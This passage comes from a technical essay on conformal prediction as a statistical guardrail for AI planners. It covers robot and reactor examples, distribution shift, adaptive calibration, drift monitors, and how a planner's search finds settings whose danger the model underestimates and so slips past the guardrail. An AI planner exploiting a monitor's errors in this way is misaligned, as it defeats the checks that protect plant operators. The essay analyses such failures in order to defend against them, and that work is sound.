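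Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights that make the cutoff smallest. They require the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise shrinking them all together would shrink the cutoff without narrowing any margin. The exact optimisation problem has a yes/no variable for every step of every run, which makes it slow to solve for long horizons. They prove that a version without these variables has the same optimal cutoff. As with any score, they can't use the same runs to choose the weights and set the final cutoff.

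They tested the method on simulated pedestrians, predicting each person's path for 2.5 seconds in 20 steps. They used 50 of the 646 calibration paths to set the weights and the rest to set the cutoff. With a target of 95%, the weighted margins contained the whole path 95.6% of the time, averaged over 100 random splits. The union bound covered 99.5% but needed much larger regions. For the altitude of a simulated F16 fighter jet over 25 steps, the weighted margins covered 95.3% and the union bound 99.3%. The union bound's regions are larger than necessary because it adds up misses as if they always fell in different runs, whereas a badly predicted run usually misses at many steps. Its regions were especially large for the pedestrians because their errors had a long tail, and the union bound uses the far end of that tail at every step.

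The difference in data requirements is even larger if the plant wants a PAC guarantee. With a union bound, all 50 margins have to be right, so the engineers must divide δ by 50 as well. For α = 10% over 50 steps:

| Construction | Fewest runs, average guarantee | Fewest runs, PAC with δ = 5% | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 499 | 3,451 | Calibrated separately for each step |
| Largest error | 9 | 29 | The same at every step |
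| Weighted largest error | 9, plus runs to set the weights | 29, plus runs to set the weights | Cutoff divided by the step's weight |

### Planning with the margins

A plant that only has to limit the peak doesn't need margins for each step. The model can't underestimate the peak by more than its largest underestimate during the run, so calibrating the peak directly gives a margin no wider than the one from a one-sided largest-error score. Margins for each step are useful when the limit changes during the run or the guardrail has to choose the minute to intervene.

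A planner can build the margins into its constraints. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates the gap between a simple model's predicted path and the real system's path, and tightens the planner's constraints to allow for it. A series of controls that solves the tightened problem in the model also solves the original problem with the required probability. With the weighted margins, the reactor's planner would have to keep the predicted temperature below 177.4 °C at minute 5 and below 164.4 °C at minute 50.

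Engineers can also fix the tolerable error and calibrate the number of steps, as *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) does. Suppose the plant can tolerate an error of 5 °C. For each of the 200 runs, the engineers count the minutes before the error first exceeds 5 °C, and take the 20th smallest count. If that is 18 minutes, there is at least a 90% probability that the model's error on a new run will stay within 5 °C for at least 18 minutes. The planner can then look up to 18 minutes ahead.

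### Bounds on physical motion

Several groups have tried trajectory calibration on robots, mostly in simulation. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) used it to park a car, and a tractor with a trailer, based on overhead images. Their world model learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict how that state will change under a proposed series of controls. Another network converts the predicted latent states into positions and headings.

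They calibrated on 1,000 held-out trajectories with α = 5%. They divided each position or heading error by the largest training error for the same quantity and step, and each trajectory's score was its largest ratio. The guardrail then checks whether any placement of the vehicle within the margins would collide, leave the permitted area or jackknife. It accepts as much of a plan as it can while still leaving the vehicle a safe way to stop. A small uncertainty in the hitch angle greatly enlarges the area to check for the trailer, even when the predicted path is almost straight.

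In 288 trials across three simulated settings, the vehicle never violated a constraint, and its parking success rates in those settings were 84%, 82% and 99%. When the researchers removed the margins but kept the guardrail, the vehicle violated constraints in two of the settings. Without the guardrail, 34% of the trailer trials were unsafe.

The theorem behind the method covers much less than the trials did. It applies to one plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, but in the trials the vehicle made a new plan every 0.2 seconds. One trailer manoeuvre lasted 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, and adding up a 5% risk for each gives a total above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The calibration trajectories also followed recorded controls, while the planner chose among thousands of candidates, and Mittal and Gupta have shown that coverage can drop when the policy changes. Finally,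 the margins cover only errors in the vehicle's motion, not mistakes in the obstacle map, which a network draws from the image. The trials are better evidence than the theorem. If they were independent draws from the situations the vehicle will face, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the violation rate would be 1.0% at δ = 5%.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, also calibrate errors in physical quantities, such as position and speed. For a given starting state, they calculate which states the system could reach at each step if the model's errors stay within the margins. If none of these is unsafe, the starting state passes. They used 1,000 calibration trajectories with α = 10% and checked 2,000 further starting states in each of seven simulated settings. If a share v of N starting states passes, their theorem gives

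P(the whole run is safe) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

With N = 2,000 and δ = 5%, the bound is 83% even if every starting state passes. In a task where a cart balances a pole, their policy kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while policies from five other training methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of the other methods matched it on drones, mainly because their drones had learned to stay in place.

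The theorem assumes conditional coverage, meaning that coverage holds for every fixed starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage, so the misses could all fall on starting states that passed. The engineers therefore have to subtract α from the share that passes instead of multiplying that share by 1 − α. The correction is small when nearly every state passes. If only half of them pass and α is 10%, the bound falls from 45% to 40%, before any allowance for the finite sample.

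Ma and colleagues found that the union bound and the weighted score usually gave almost the same result, though the union bound was better on one drone task. They attribute this difference to errors of similar size at every step, which make the best weights nearly equal. That explanation is incomplete, because equal weights give the plain largest-error score, not a union bound. Still, the result shows that the advantage Cleaveland and colleagues measured for the weighted score doesn't carry over to every system.

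### A bound in the latent space

Many world models that work from images have no physical state to calibrate. *Pixels to Proofs* therefore calibrates errors in the latent state, one step at a time. A separate network estimates how large the error is likely to be in each direction, and the score measures the actual error relative to that estimate. The method sets the risk for each step at α divided by the number of steps, then calculates how far errors within the resulting bounds could push the latent state off its planned path. A feedback controller keeps correcting these deviations, so the errors don't simply add up as they did in the 42 °C example.

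Under the resulting theorem, the latent state stays within the calculated region at every step with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem assumes that each error in operation is exchangeable with the calibration errors, which is doubtful if early and late steps differ. Drawing one step at random from each calibration run would be safer. The state at a random step of a new run then falls outside the region with probability at most α/T, where T is the number of steps. The expected number of such misses in the whole run is therefore at most α, which also bounds the probability of any miss. For the reactor, this again requires at least 499 runs, all collected under the same controller that will operate the plant.

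Simulations tested the method on three tasks, each with 35 combinations of start and goal. A two-jointed arm satisfied its constraints in every trial, both with the calibrated margins and without them. A pair of arms holding a rope also satisfied their constraints in every trial, compared with 69% when the same planner ran without the margins. An arm carrying a cube stayed below its height limit in 94% of trials, compared with 31% without the margins.

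However, keeping the latent state within a region doesn't guarantee that the system avoids the obstacle, because the planner relies on another network to decide which latent states are safe. This network was also calibrated, on images that violate the constraint, but the theorem covers only the path of the latent state and the controls.

### Familiar transitions and average chances

A world model can also wrongly predict a safe future. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a model trained without examples of a car entering a certain dangerous area. When the model predicts what happens there, the imagined car jumps to a safe place. The predicted image looks normal, so checking the image alone would not reveal the error.

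Their guardrail instead trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. It treats strong disagreement itself as a danger and steers the robot away from it. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using familiar transitions held out from training, so that at most a share α of these raise an alarm. This limits false alarms but not the share of unfamiliar transitions that go undetected. A smaller α raises the threshold, which makes the guardrail less cautious. The evidence that the guardrail prevents harm comes from tests rather than the conformal guarantee. Seo and colleagues report that in simulation and on a real robot arm, including a game of Jenga, it detected dangers early and proposed reliable safe actions.

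Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, calibrate the predicted chance of safety. Their models use observations of a simulated racing car, or a cart balancing a pole, to estimate the probability that it will be safe a given number of steps later. For the car, they sort 60,000 validation samples into bins by predicted probability. Within each bin, they repeatedly draw random groups of samples and compare the average prediction with the share that was actually safe. They use the differences as scores to set a cutoff, which is meant to bound the error for the next group from the same bin.

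This guarantee covers an average over a bin of recorded situations, and a very dangerous situation can share a bin with many harmless ones. It also covers only a single future moment, so a car that leaves the track and returns before that moment counts as safe. As printed, the algorithm also mistakenly ranks the scores as if there were only half as many. With 100 groups and α = 10%, it picks the 46th smallest error instead of the 91st, and a new group's error would exceed the chosen value more than half the time.

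The successor paper, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), addresses forecasts that drift. As errors build up, the predicted images look less like the safety classifier's training images, and the classifier mistakes more unsafe futures for safe ones. The researchers adapt the classifier to the predicted images without new labels, and report substantially fewer of these mistakes in tests that included small physical racing cars. But a classifier that changes during operation is no longer the one the engineers calibrated, so a plant using this approach would have to recalibrate after each change.

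### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

These guarantees differ in what they leave open. In each case, harm can occur even though the calibrated bound holds:

| Work | What the score measures | How harm can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| *JEPA-Shield* | Error in position and heading | The obstacle map is wrong |
| Ma and colleagues | Error in the physical state | The hazard depends on a quantity outside that state |
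| *Pixels to Proofs* | Error in the latent state | A dangerous situation has a latent state that looks safe |
| Seo and colleagues | Disagreement on familiar transitions | The networks agree on a wrong prediction |
| Mao and colleagues (2024) | Error in the average chance of safety | A risky case sits in a mostly safe bin |

For a latent bound, the gap can be written as a sum:

P(harm) ≤ P(the latent state leaves its region) + P(harm while it stays inside)

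Calibrating the latent error limits only the first term. The second can be large if two situations that differ in safety have almost the same latent state. Suppose the reactor's model receives only a camera image of the vessel, and the vessel looks the same at 170 °C as at 190 °C. The model can predict the next latent state almost perfectly in both cases, so the conformal margin is narrow and valid, but the guardrail cannot detect that the vessel is too hot.

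Training often encourages this. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting a model's reward but differ in ways that matter for choosing a safe action. A model that keeps only what its task requires may therefore discard information about a hazard.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy demonstrated the problem with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The guardrail had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C, which counted as harm. A guardrail with both an ordinary and an infrared camera did so in all 20 trials, while one with only the ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 85% of them. The researchers estimated that ordinary images remove about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating and infrared images about 80%. Simple accuracy would have hidden much of this difference, since it was 87% for the ordinary camera and 97%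 for the infrared one.

In a simulated version, a vehicle sits on a hot surface, and burns become visible to the ordinary camera only after the vehicle drives off. The camera-only guardrail learned to keep the vehicle on the hot surface, where it overheats but no burn appears. If the calibration labels had come from the same camera, a conformal bound on visible burns would have held even while the vehicle overheated.

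The researchers got better results with the wax by training another model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, then running it with only the ordinary camera. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but usually earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. The ordinary images still contained little information about the current temperature. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, even though it couldn't tell how close the wax was to the limit.

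Calibration can expose a missing hazard if the score compares the prediction with a measurement of the harmful quantity itself. For example, after calibration on real spills, the camera-only rice guardrail blocked most pours, even from empty bottles. For the reactor, the engineers should convert the latent state into a temperature and compare it with a thermometer inside the vessel. If the latent state leaves out the heat, the errors will be large, and so will the margin. The plant will lose some production, but the engineers will know that the model is missing something. The bound would still not cover a hot spot between two thermometers, because the calibration data don't contain it either.

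## When deployment differs from the calibration data

Every guarantee so far assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. This assumption rarely holds exactly, even when people try hard to satisfy it. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections by following the original procedures. Published classifiers made 50–100% more errors on the new images.

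The right repair depends on what has changed. In covariate shift, the plant uses different settings but the reactor responds to each one as before. If the reactor responds differently to the same settings, as it does when the catalyst ages, the change is called concept shift. Repairs for covariate shift also require that nobody used the calibration results to choose the new conditions, so they don't cover a policy selected using those results.

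### New settings, same reactor

Suppose 50 of the plant's 1,000 calibration runs had a high feed rate, and an AI now proposes a high feed rate for half of all runs. In the invented data, the old margin of 9.9 °C misses 30 of the 50 high-feed runs and 69 of the other 950, or 9.9% overall. It would miss about 34% of runs in the new mix.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which fixes this by weighting calibration runs unequally. Each run's weight is its likelihood ratio w, the probability of its setting in deployment divided by the probability of that setting in the calibration data. Here w is 50%/5% = 10 for a high-feed run and 50%/95% ≈ 0.53 for any other.

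The proof extends the earlier ranking argument. Imagine that we have the records of all 1,001 runs but have forgotten which one is new. If p is the probability density of a record in the calibration data, its density in deployment is w × p, because the reactor's response to each setting hasn't changed. The probability that run i is the new one is therefore proportional to w(xᵢ), where xᵢ is its setting, times the product of p over all 1,001 records. That product is the same whichever run is new, so it cancels:

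P(run i is the new one) = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(x₁₀₀₁)]

With equal weights this is 1/1,001, as before. With unequal weights, the cutoff becomes the smallest error for which the runs with errors at or below it account for at least 1 − α of the total weight. As in the unweighted method, the new run's error is treated as above every cutoff.

For a new high-feed run, the total weight is 1,010, and α = 10% of that is 101. The new run has a weight of 10, so the runs above the cutoff may hold at most 91. In the invented data, the 972nd smallest error meets this limit, with 8 high-feed runs and 20 others above it. The margin grows to 15 °C. For a high-feed setting with a predicted peak of 168 °C, the prediction set is 153 to 183 °C, so the guardrail would block that setting.

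Weighting uses up data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which gives about 190 for the plant's 1,000 runs. Strict targets suffer most. The prediction set is infinite whenever the new run's own weight exceeds a share α of the total, so a high-feed run needs about ten times as many calibration runs as it would without weighting, or 990 for α = 1%. And if the AI proposes feed rates that no operator would ever have used, no weight can help, because the calibration data contain nothing to count more heavily.

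Like ordinary marginal coverage, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) derives PAC-style versions, which also require a known likelihood ratio. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighting for label shift, where some outcomes become more common but the distribution of situations for each outcome stays the same.

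### When the weights are estimated

A plant's engineers seldom know the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate it without measuring any new peaks. They mix settings from the calibration data with settings proposed in deployment and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier gives a setting a probability h of coming from deployment, its weight is h/(1 − h), up to a constant that cancels.

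Tibshirani and colleagues tested this weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits. They created a shift by resampling the test data. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, the true weights raised this to 90.8%, and weights from two kinds of classifier gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size explained the difference. The random forest classifier sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of coming from the shifted data. This makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited the forest's probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

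When a new policy causes the shift, the ratio has a useful structure. Mittal and Gupta split it into a part for the situations the system meets and a part for the actions it takes in them:

w(situation, action) = [P_new(situation) / P_old(situation)] × [P_new(action | situation) / P_old(action | situation)]

If both policies choose at random with recorded probabilities, the second factor is one recorded probability divided by the other. The first factor equals 1 for a single decision in a situation drawn from a fixed mix, but it can differ from 1 once earlier decisions affect later situations. For example, high-feed runs might leave residue in the vessel, so later runs start from conditions the old policy rarely produced.

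Mittal and Gupta also bound the damage from wrong weights. Estimated weights are exactly right for some distribution, just not necessarily the one the plant faces. Call the real deployment distribution Q and the one that the weights describe Q̂. The total variation between them, TV(Q, Q̂), is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A miss is an event, and under Q̂ its probability is at most α, so

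P(miss in deployment) ≤ α + TV(Q, Q̂)

as long as the engineers estimate the weights on separate data.

Their robot-arm experiment tested this repair as well. Its 192 recorded movements came from 15 sessions of picking up, pushing or folding things, and the size of a movement had a correlation of 0.80 with the world model's error. For each strength of shift towards larger movements, the researchers drew 500 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases from the recordings and repeated this 50 times:

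| Total variation between calibration and test mix | Coverage without weights | Coverage with learned weights | Coverage with weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size (uncapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The learned weights did almost exactly as well as the true ones, which gave 91.0% coverage under the strongest shift. The average margin was about 8% wider than with no shift. Capping the weights to stop a few cases from dominating lowered coverage to 83.8%. It raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but it also raised the total variation between Q and Q̂ from 0.9% to 18.7%.

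This was a favourable test. The shift depended only on the size of the movement, and the classifier had the right form to learn it. A reactor with forty sensor readings would be harder. The researchers could also calculate the total variation exactly because they had designed both mixes. A second bound uses only the gap between the classifier's average loss and the best possible average loss, which a plant could try to estimate. Under the strongest shift, this bound guaranteed 66.5% coverage, while the bound using the exact total variation guaranteed 89.1%.

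### Why small risks are harder

At α = 10%, a total variation of 0.9% hardly matters, because it raises the bound on the miss rate only from 10% to 10.9%. At α = 0.01%, the same error is ninety times the target and raises the bound to 0.91%. The actual miss rate could be that high, since the weights might not account for a kind of run that makes up 0.9% of deployment, and every one of those runs might overheat.

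A different assumption suits small risks better. If no case is more than K times as probable under Q as under Q̂, then no event is either, so

P(miss in deployment) ≤ K × α

An error in the weights now multiplies the risk by at most K instead of adding to it. With K = 1.5, a risk of 0.01% becomes at most 0.015%.

The same two inequalities apply if the plant uses no weights at all and compares deployment directly with the calibration data. In Mittal and Gupta's strongest shift, the likelihood ratio ranged from 0.05 to 20.09 and the total variation was 63.7%. The bounds on the miss rate are then:

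| α | Adding the total variation | Multiplying by the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.7% | no useful bound |
| 1% | 64.7% | 20.1% |
| 0.01% | 63.7% | 0.2% |

The measured miss rate at α = 10% was 45%. To meet a strict target, plant operators who trust a limit of K = 20 could skip the weights and calibrate at α/20. A 1% miss rate would then require at least 1,999 calibration runs.

But K has to hold for every kind of run, and a sample provides little information about the rarest ones. A type of setting that makes up one proposal in 10,000 will probably be absent from 1,000 logged proposals, and if the weights leave it out, K is infinite. The best evidence for K comes from knowing the policies themselves. If the old policy gave every permitted setting at least a twentieth of the probability that the new one gives it, the action part of the ratio cannot exceed 20. Human operators don't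 record such probabilities, which is a good reason to randomise some of the calibration runs, within safe limits.

### When the reactor itself changes

As a catalyst ages, the peaks rise while the settings stay the same. A classifier cannot distinguish the old settings from the new ones, so all the weights equal 1 and the wrapper returns the same margin as before.

No method can fix this using unlabelled data alone. Whatever method the plant uses, its prediction set depends only on the old runs and the new settings. Two reactors could share both, yet one could still behave as it did while the other's peaks now always fall outside the set. The method returns the same set for both, so it cannot guarantee coverage for the second. The label-free adaptation that Mao and colleagues used is not a counterexample, because their evidence that it helped came from labelled tests.

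The two kinds of change are also hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose operators used to lower the feed rate whenever a drum of feedstock smelled wrong, and nobody wrote this down. All the high-feed runs in the logs then had good feedstock. An AI that cannot smell the drums will propose high feed rates for bad feedstock too, and the peaks will be higher than those logged at the same settings. Weighting by the recorded settings won't help, even though only the policy has changed and the chemistry is the same. Cauchois and colleagues cite hidden causes like this one as a reason to doubt that changes in practice are limited to covariate shift.

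### Preparing for the worst case

If the plant cannot know how the reactor will change, it can assume a limit on the size of the change and calibrate for the worst case within it. Robust validation does this for the distribution of the scores, so the cause of the change doesn't matter. Cauchois and colleagues show that the worst case depends only on the original miss rate m and the permitted amount of change, whatever the shape of the score distribution. If V is the variance of the likelihood ratio between the new scores and the old, their formula amounts to

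worst miss rate = m + √(V × m × (1 − m))

A V of 0.1 is a mild change, about what happens when high-feed runs rise from 5% to 12% of the total. To keep the worst-case miss rate at 10% under this change, the engineers must calibrate at 3.9%. A worst case of 1% requires calibrating at 0.084%, which takes about 1,200 runs, and a worst case of 0.01% requires calibrating at about one in ten million. The required level shrinks roughly with the square of the target, so this protection is practical for common errors but impractical for rare ones.

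The limit on V is also an assumption, and old data can't confirm it. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible value from variation within the existing data, an approach they call heuristic. A plant with logs from ten past catalysts could base the limit on how much the errors differed between catalysts, but a plant on its first catalyst would have to guess.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not fix the size of the change in advance. They bound how much coverage it can cost:

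coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight that the engineers give to calibration run i, and dᵢ measures how much swapping run i with the new run would matter. For independent runs, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between their distributions. The engineers must choose the weights without looking at the data, and would normally give more weight to recent runs.

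Suppose the catalyst's ageing shifts the data distribution by 0.01 percentage points of total variation with each run. With equal weights on the last 1,000 runs, the average distance to the new run is about 5 points, so coverage could fall by up to twice that, or 10 points. If each run instead gets 99% of the weight of the run after it, the weighted average age of the runs drops to about 99 runs and the possible loss to 2 points. However, the new run then has just over 1% of the total weight, so any target error rate of 1% or lower gives an infinite prediction set.

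Unlike the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues, these weights don't reduce coverage if nothing has changed. The bound also holds with distances between scores instead of whole records, so changes that don't affect the errors add no penalty. On records of electricity use in Australia, ordinary 90% intervals had coverage far below 90% over a long stretch, while the weighted intervals stayed close to 90%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from coverage to expected loss. The penalty again adds to α, and it depends on distances that are unknown in a real plant. The bound therefore explains why conformal prediction often still works under mild drift, but it doesn't provide a number to put in a certificate for the plant.

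### Learning from misses

If the plant measures each peak soon after predicting it, it can correct the wrapper as it goes. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaces the fixed α in the calibration formula with a working level a that changes after every run:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

The error errₜ is 1 if the prediction set at run t missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working level by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next margin. Each covered run raises the level by 0.05 points, so nine covered runs cancel one miss.

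This simple rule has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. When a falls below 0, the prediction set contains every temperature, so a miss is impossible and a must rise. When a exceeds 1, the set is empty, a miss is certain, and a must fall. The working level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But it is also the starting level plus γ times the running sum of α − errₜ, so that sum can't grow without limit either. After T runs,

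|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

For the plant, starting at a₁ = 10%, the right side is 181/T, so the observed miss rate is within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 runs and within 2 points after 10,000, even if an adversary chooses the peaks. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily swings in share prices. A fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version kept coverage close to 90%.

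The guarantee applies only to the long-run count of misses, so misses can cluster just after a sudden change if later runs make up for them. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods and adjusts to changes of varying size, but interpreting these bounds as coverage requires assuming that the scores behave smoothly.

The correction can make margins less accurate even when nothing changes. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that with a constant step size the margin moves after every observation, so coverage on the next run keeps fluctuating however much data the plant has. With the numbers above, the total count of misses can never stray more than 181 from its target. Over a million runs, chance alone would typically move a perfectly calibrated wrapper's count by about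 300. To keep the count closer to its target than chance would, a rule must sometimes make its margins too wide or too narrow. Gui and colleagues prove that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable once the permitted deviation in the count grows more slowly than the square root of the number of runs. With a looser limit, a wrapper can match ordinary conformal prediction on steady data, up to a constant factor, and still keep a long-run guarantee on any data.

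For safety, the main problem with the rule is that it relies on mistakes to adjust. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) also criticize it for reacting the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. Their version takes a larger step after a miss that breaks a safety limit, in proportion to the damage, and bounds both the long-run frequency of violations and the long-run average damage from them. These bounds suit a reactor that sometimes spoils a batch, but they don't help if the first violation destroys the vessel and ends the run.

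A miss need not be harmful. If the network predicts 140 °C and the peak reaches 160 °C, the miss shows that the wrapper's margin is too small, and nobody gets hurt. If the plant drifts gradually and many runs stay far below the limit, the wrapper could correct its margin in time. This works less well when the change is sudden, or when errors at cool settings are a poor guide to errors near the limit.

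In any case, the rule does not work for very small targets. With α = 0.01% and the same step size, a single miss pushes the working level below zero, and it needs about 9,800 covered runs to return to zero. Until then, every prediction set is infinite and the guardrail blocks every proposal. Blocked proposals produce no measurements, so the level may never recover unless the plant keeps running a fallback setting known to be safe by other means.

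### Raising an alarm

The plant can also keep the calibrated margin and watch for signs that it no longer applies, instead of adjusting the wrapper continually. Conformal test martingales do this by betting. After each run, the monitor calculates p, the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. If the runs are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and earlier values don't help to predict it. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the next p at fair odds. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which gains when the new error is unusually large and breaks even on average if nothing has changed.

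Ville's inequality, used earlier to bound the posterior weight of the truth, implies that if the runs stay exchangeable, the gambler has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying the money by c. A monitor that raises an alarm at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

An ordinary monitor of this kind also reacts to harmless changes, such as a move to cooler settings. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines it with the weights from weighted conformal prediction. If the settings have changed but the reactor has not, correct weights make p uniform again and the gambler stops winning. A second monitor tracks only the settings. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the reactor's response has probably changed. If both do, the settings have probably moved too far for the weights to correct.

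The theorem originally published in WATCH on the independence of successive p-values omitted a condition, and Prinster and colleagues later gave a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem allows each new case to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Their tests meet this condition, but a controller that reacts to the most recent run might violate it.

On three public data sets in which the response changed, WATCH took an average of 116, 173 and 190 cases to raise an alarm, with a 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm. A method that tracked the miss rate directly took 537 to 803. If the plant can tolerate about one false alarm every 20,000 runs, the delays for WATCH fall to between 102 and 156. If a change raises the reactor's miss rate from 1% to 10% and the alarm comes after 150 runs, the plant will have had about 15 misses by then instead of one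 or two.

These averages may understate the delay in a plant that has run well for years. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that with standard conformal martingales the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period before the change. The gambler loses money on useless bets during that period and has to win it back. Their remedy is in effect to divide the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting on a different run, so that the one who starts just after the change has no losses to recover. In one simulation, this method detected a late change about 350 times faster.

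Dividing the money also delays detection. After 10,000 quiet runs, the gambler who starts when the shift occurs holds roughly 1/10,000 of the total and must multiply it by about a million to trigger an alarm at c = 100. That takes 13.8 nats of evidence, and each run supplies on average at most the relative entropy between the new scores and the old. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that no monitor with a fixed limit on false alarms can avoid a delay that grows with the logarithm of the quiet period, even if it knows both distributions in advance.

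If errors follow a bell curve and their average rises by 1.2 standard deviations, each run supplies 0.72 nats of evidence, and the alarm comes after about 20 runs. If the average rises by only 0.1 standard deviations, each run supplies 0.005 nats, and the alarm takes about 2,800 runs. A drift that small would hardly affect the margin, so the slow response does little damage here.

Liu and colleagues designed their monitor to track inputs, since labels often arrive late or not at all. It compares each new score with a fixed reference set, so shifted cases can't gradually enter the comparison and start to look normal. When a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 unshifted cases, the monitor detected it two to five times faster than earlier conformal monitors did. However, it cannot detect an ageing catalyst, because ageing leaves the inputs unchanged.

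Monitoring is weakest when a change affects only the rare harmful runs. Suppose a new impurity raises the rate of overheating from one run in 100,000 to one in 1,000 and leaves other runs unchanged. Each run then supplies about 0.0036 nats, even if the monitor records exactly which runs overheat. Reaching 13.8 nats takes about 3,800 runs, during which the vessel overheats about four times.

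## When the system chooses its actions using the calibrated model

The repairs for changed conditions assume that nobody uses the calibration results to choose the new settings. A planner violates this assumption when it searches for high-yield settings that the guardrail will release, and it tends to find settings whose danger the network underestimates.

### How a search finds the errors

Suppose an AI considers 100 settings that would all peak just above 180 °C. The guardrail with the 99% upper limit releases a setting only if its predicted peak is 163.2 °C or less, so the network would have to underestimate the peak by about 17 °C. In the invented data, this happens in about 1% of runs. If the errors at the 100 settings are independent, the probability that at least one of them passes is

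1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If hotter runs also give higher yields, the AI will choose a harmful setting that passes the guardrail over any safe one. The guardrail passes only one harmful setting in 100 on average, but the plant will run a harmful setting if even one passes. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 9.6% with 10 harmful settings and above 99.99% with 1,000. If all the errors rose and fell together, it would stay at 1%, so a search among near-identical settings is less dangerous than a wide one.

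Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that selection itself causes it, even when every estimate is right on average. If 100 settings have the same true peak and the network's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the lowest of the 100 predictions is on average 12.5 °C too low. Repeated rounds make this worse because each one moves the planner further from the data on which its estimates are reliable.

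The crudest repair is to divide α by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates and a total risk of 1%, each gets 0.01%, which takes at least 9,999 calibration runs. For 10,000 candidates it takes 999,999. Each candidate, considered alone, must also resemble a calibration run, and a planner that adjusts its settings continuously has no fixed number of candidates. (The plausible-set bound for Bayesian predictors covers every action at once, so a search can't escape it, but it needs the true theory on the list.)

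### When the training data determine the next action

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study a planner that learns from one batch of data and then proposes new settings. They call the resulting change feedback covariate shift. The training data also determine which settings come next, so the new case depends on the old ones.

A plant with plenty of data can avoid the difficulty by training the network and fixing the planner before anyone looks at the calibration runs. Conditional on the training data, the planner is then one fixed policy, so ordinary weighted conformal prediction applies.

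A plant with few runs may prefer full conformal prediction, which uses every run for both training and calibration. Each run's weight then depends on how likely the planner would have been to choose that run's setting if that run had been the new one and all the others had been the training data.

wᵢ ∝ P(a planner trained on all the other runs chooses setting i) / P_old(setting i)

"All the other runs" includes the new one, whose peak is still unknown, so the algorithm repeats the calculation for every possible temperature. With 1,000 runs and 1,600 temperatures, it trains 1.6 million models. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, two standard statistical models, the predictions change linearly with the hypothetical temperature, so 1,001 fits are enough.

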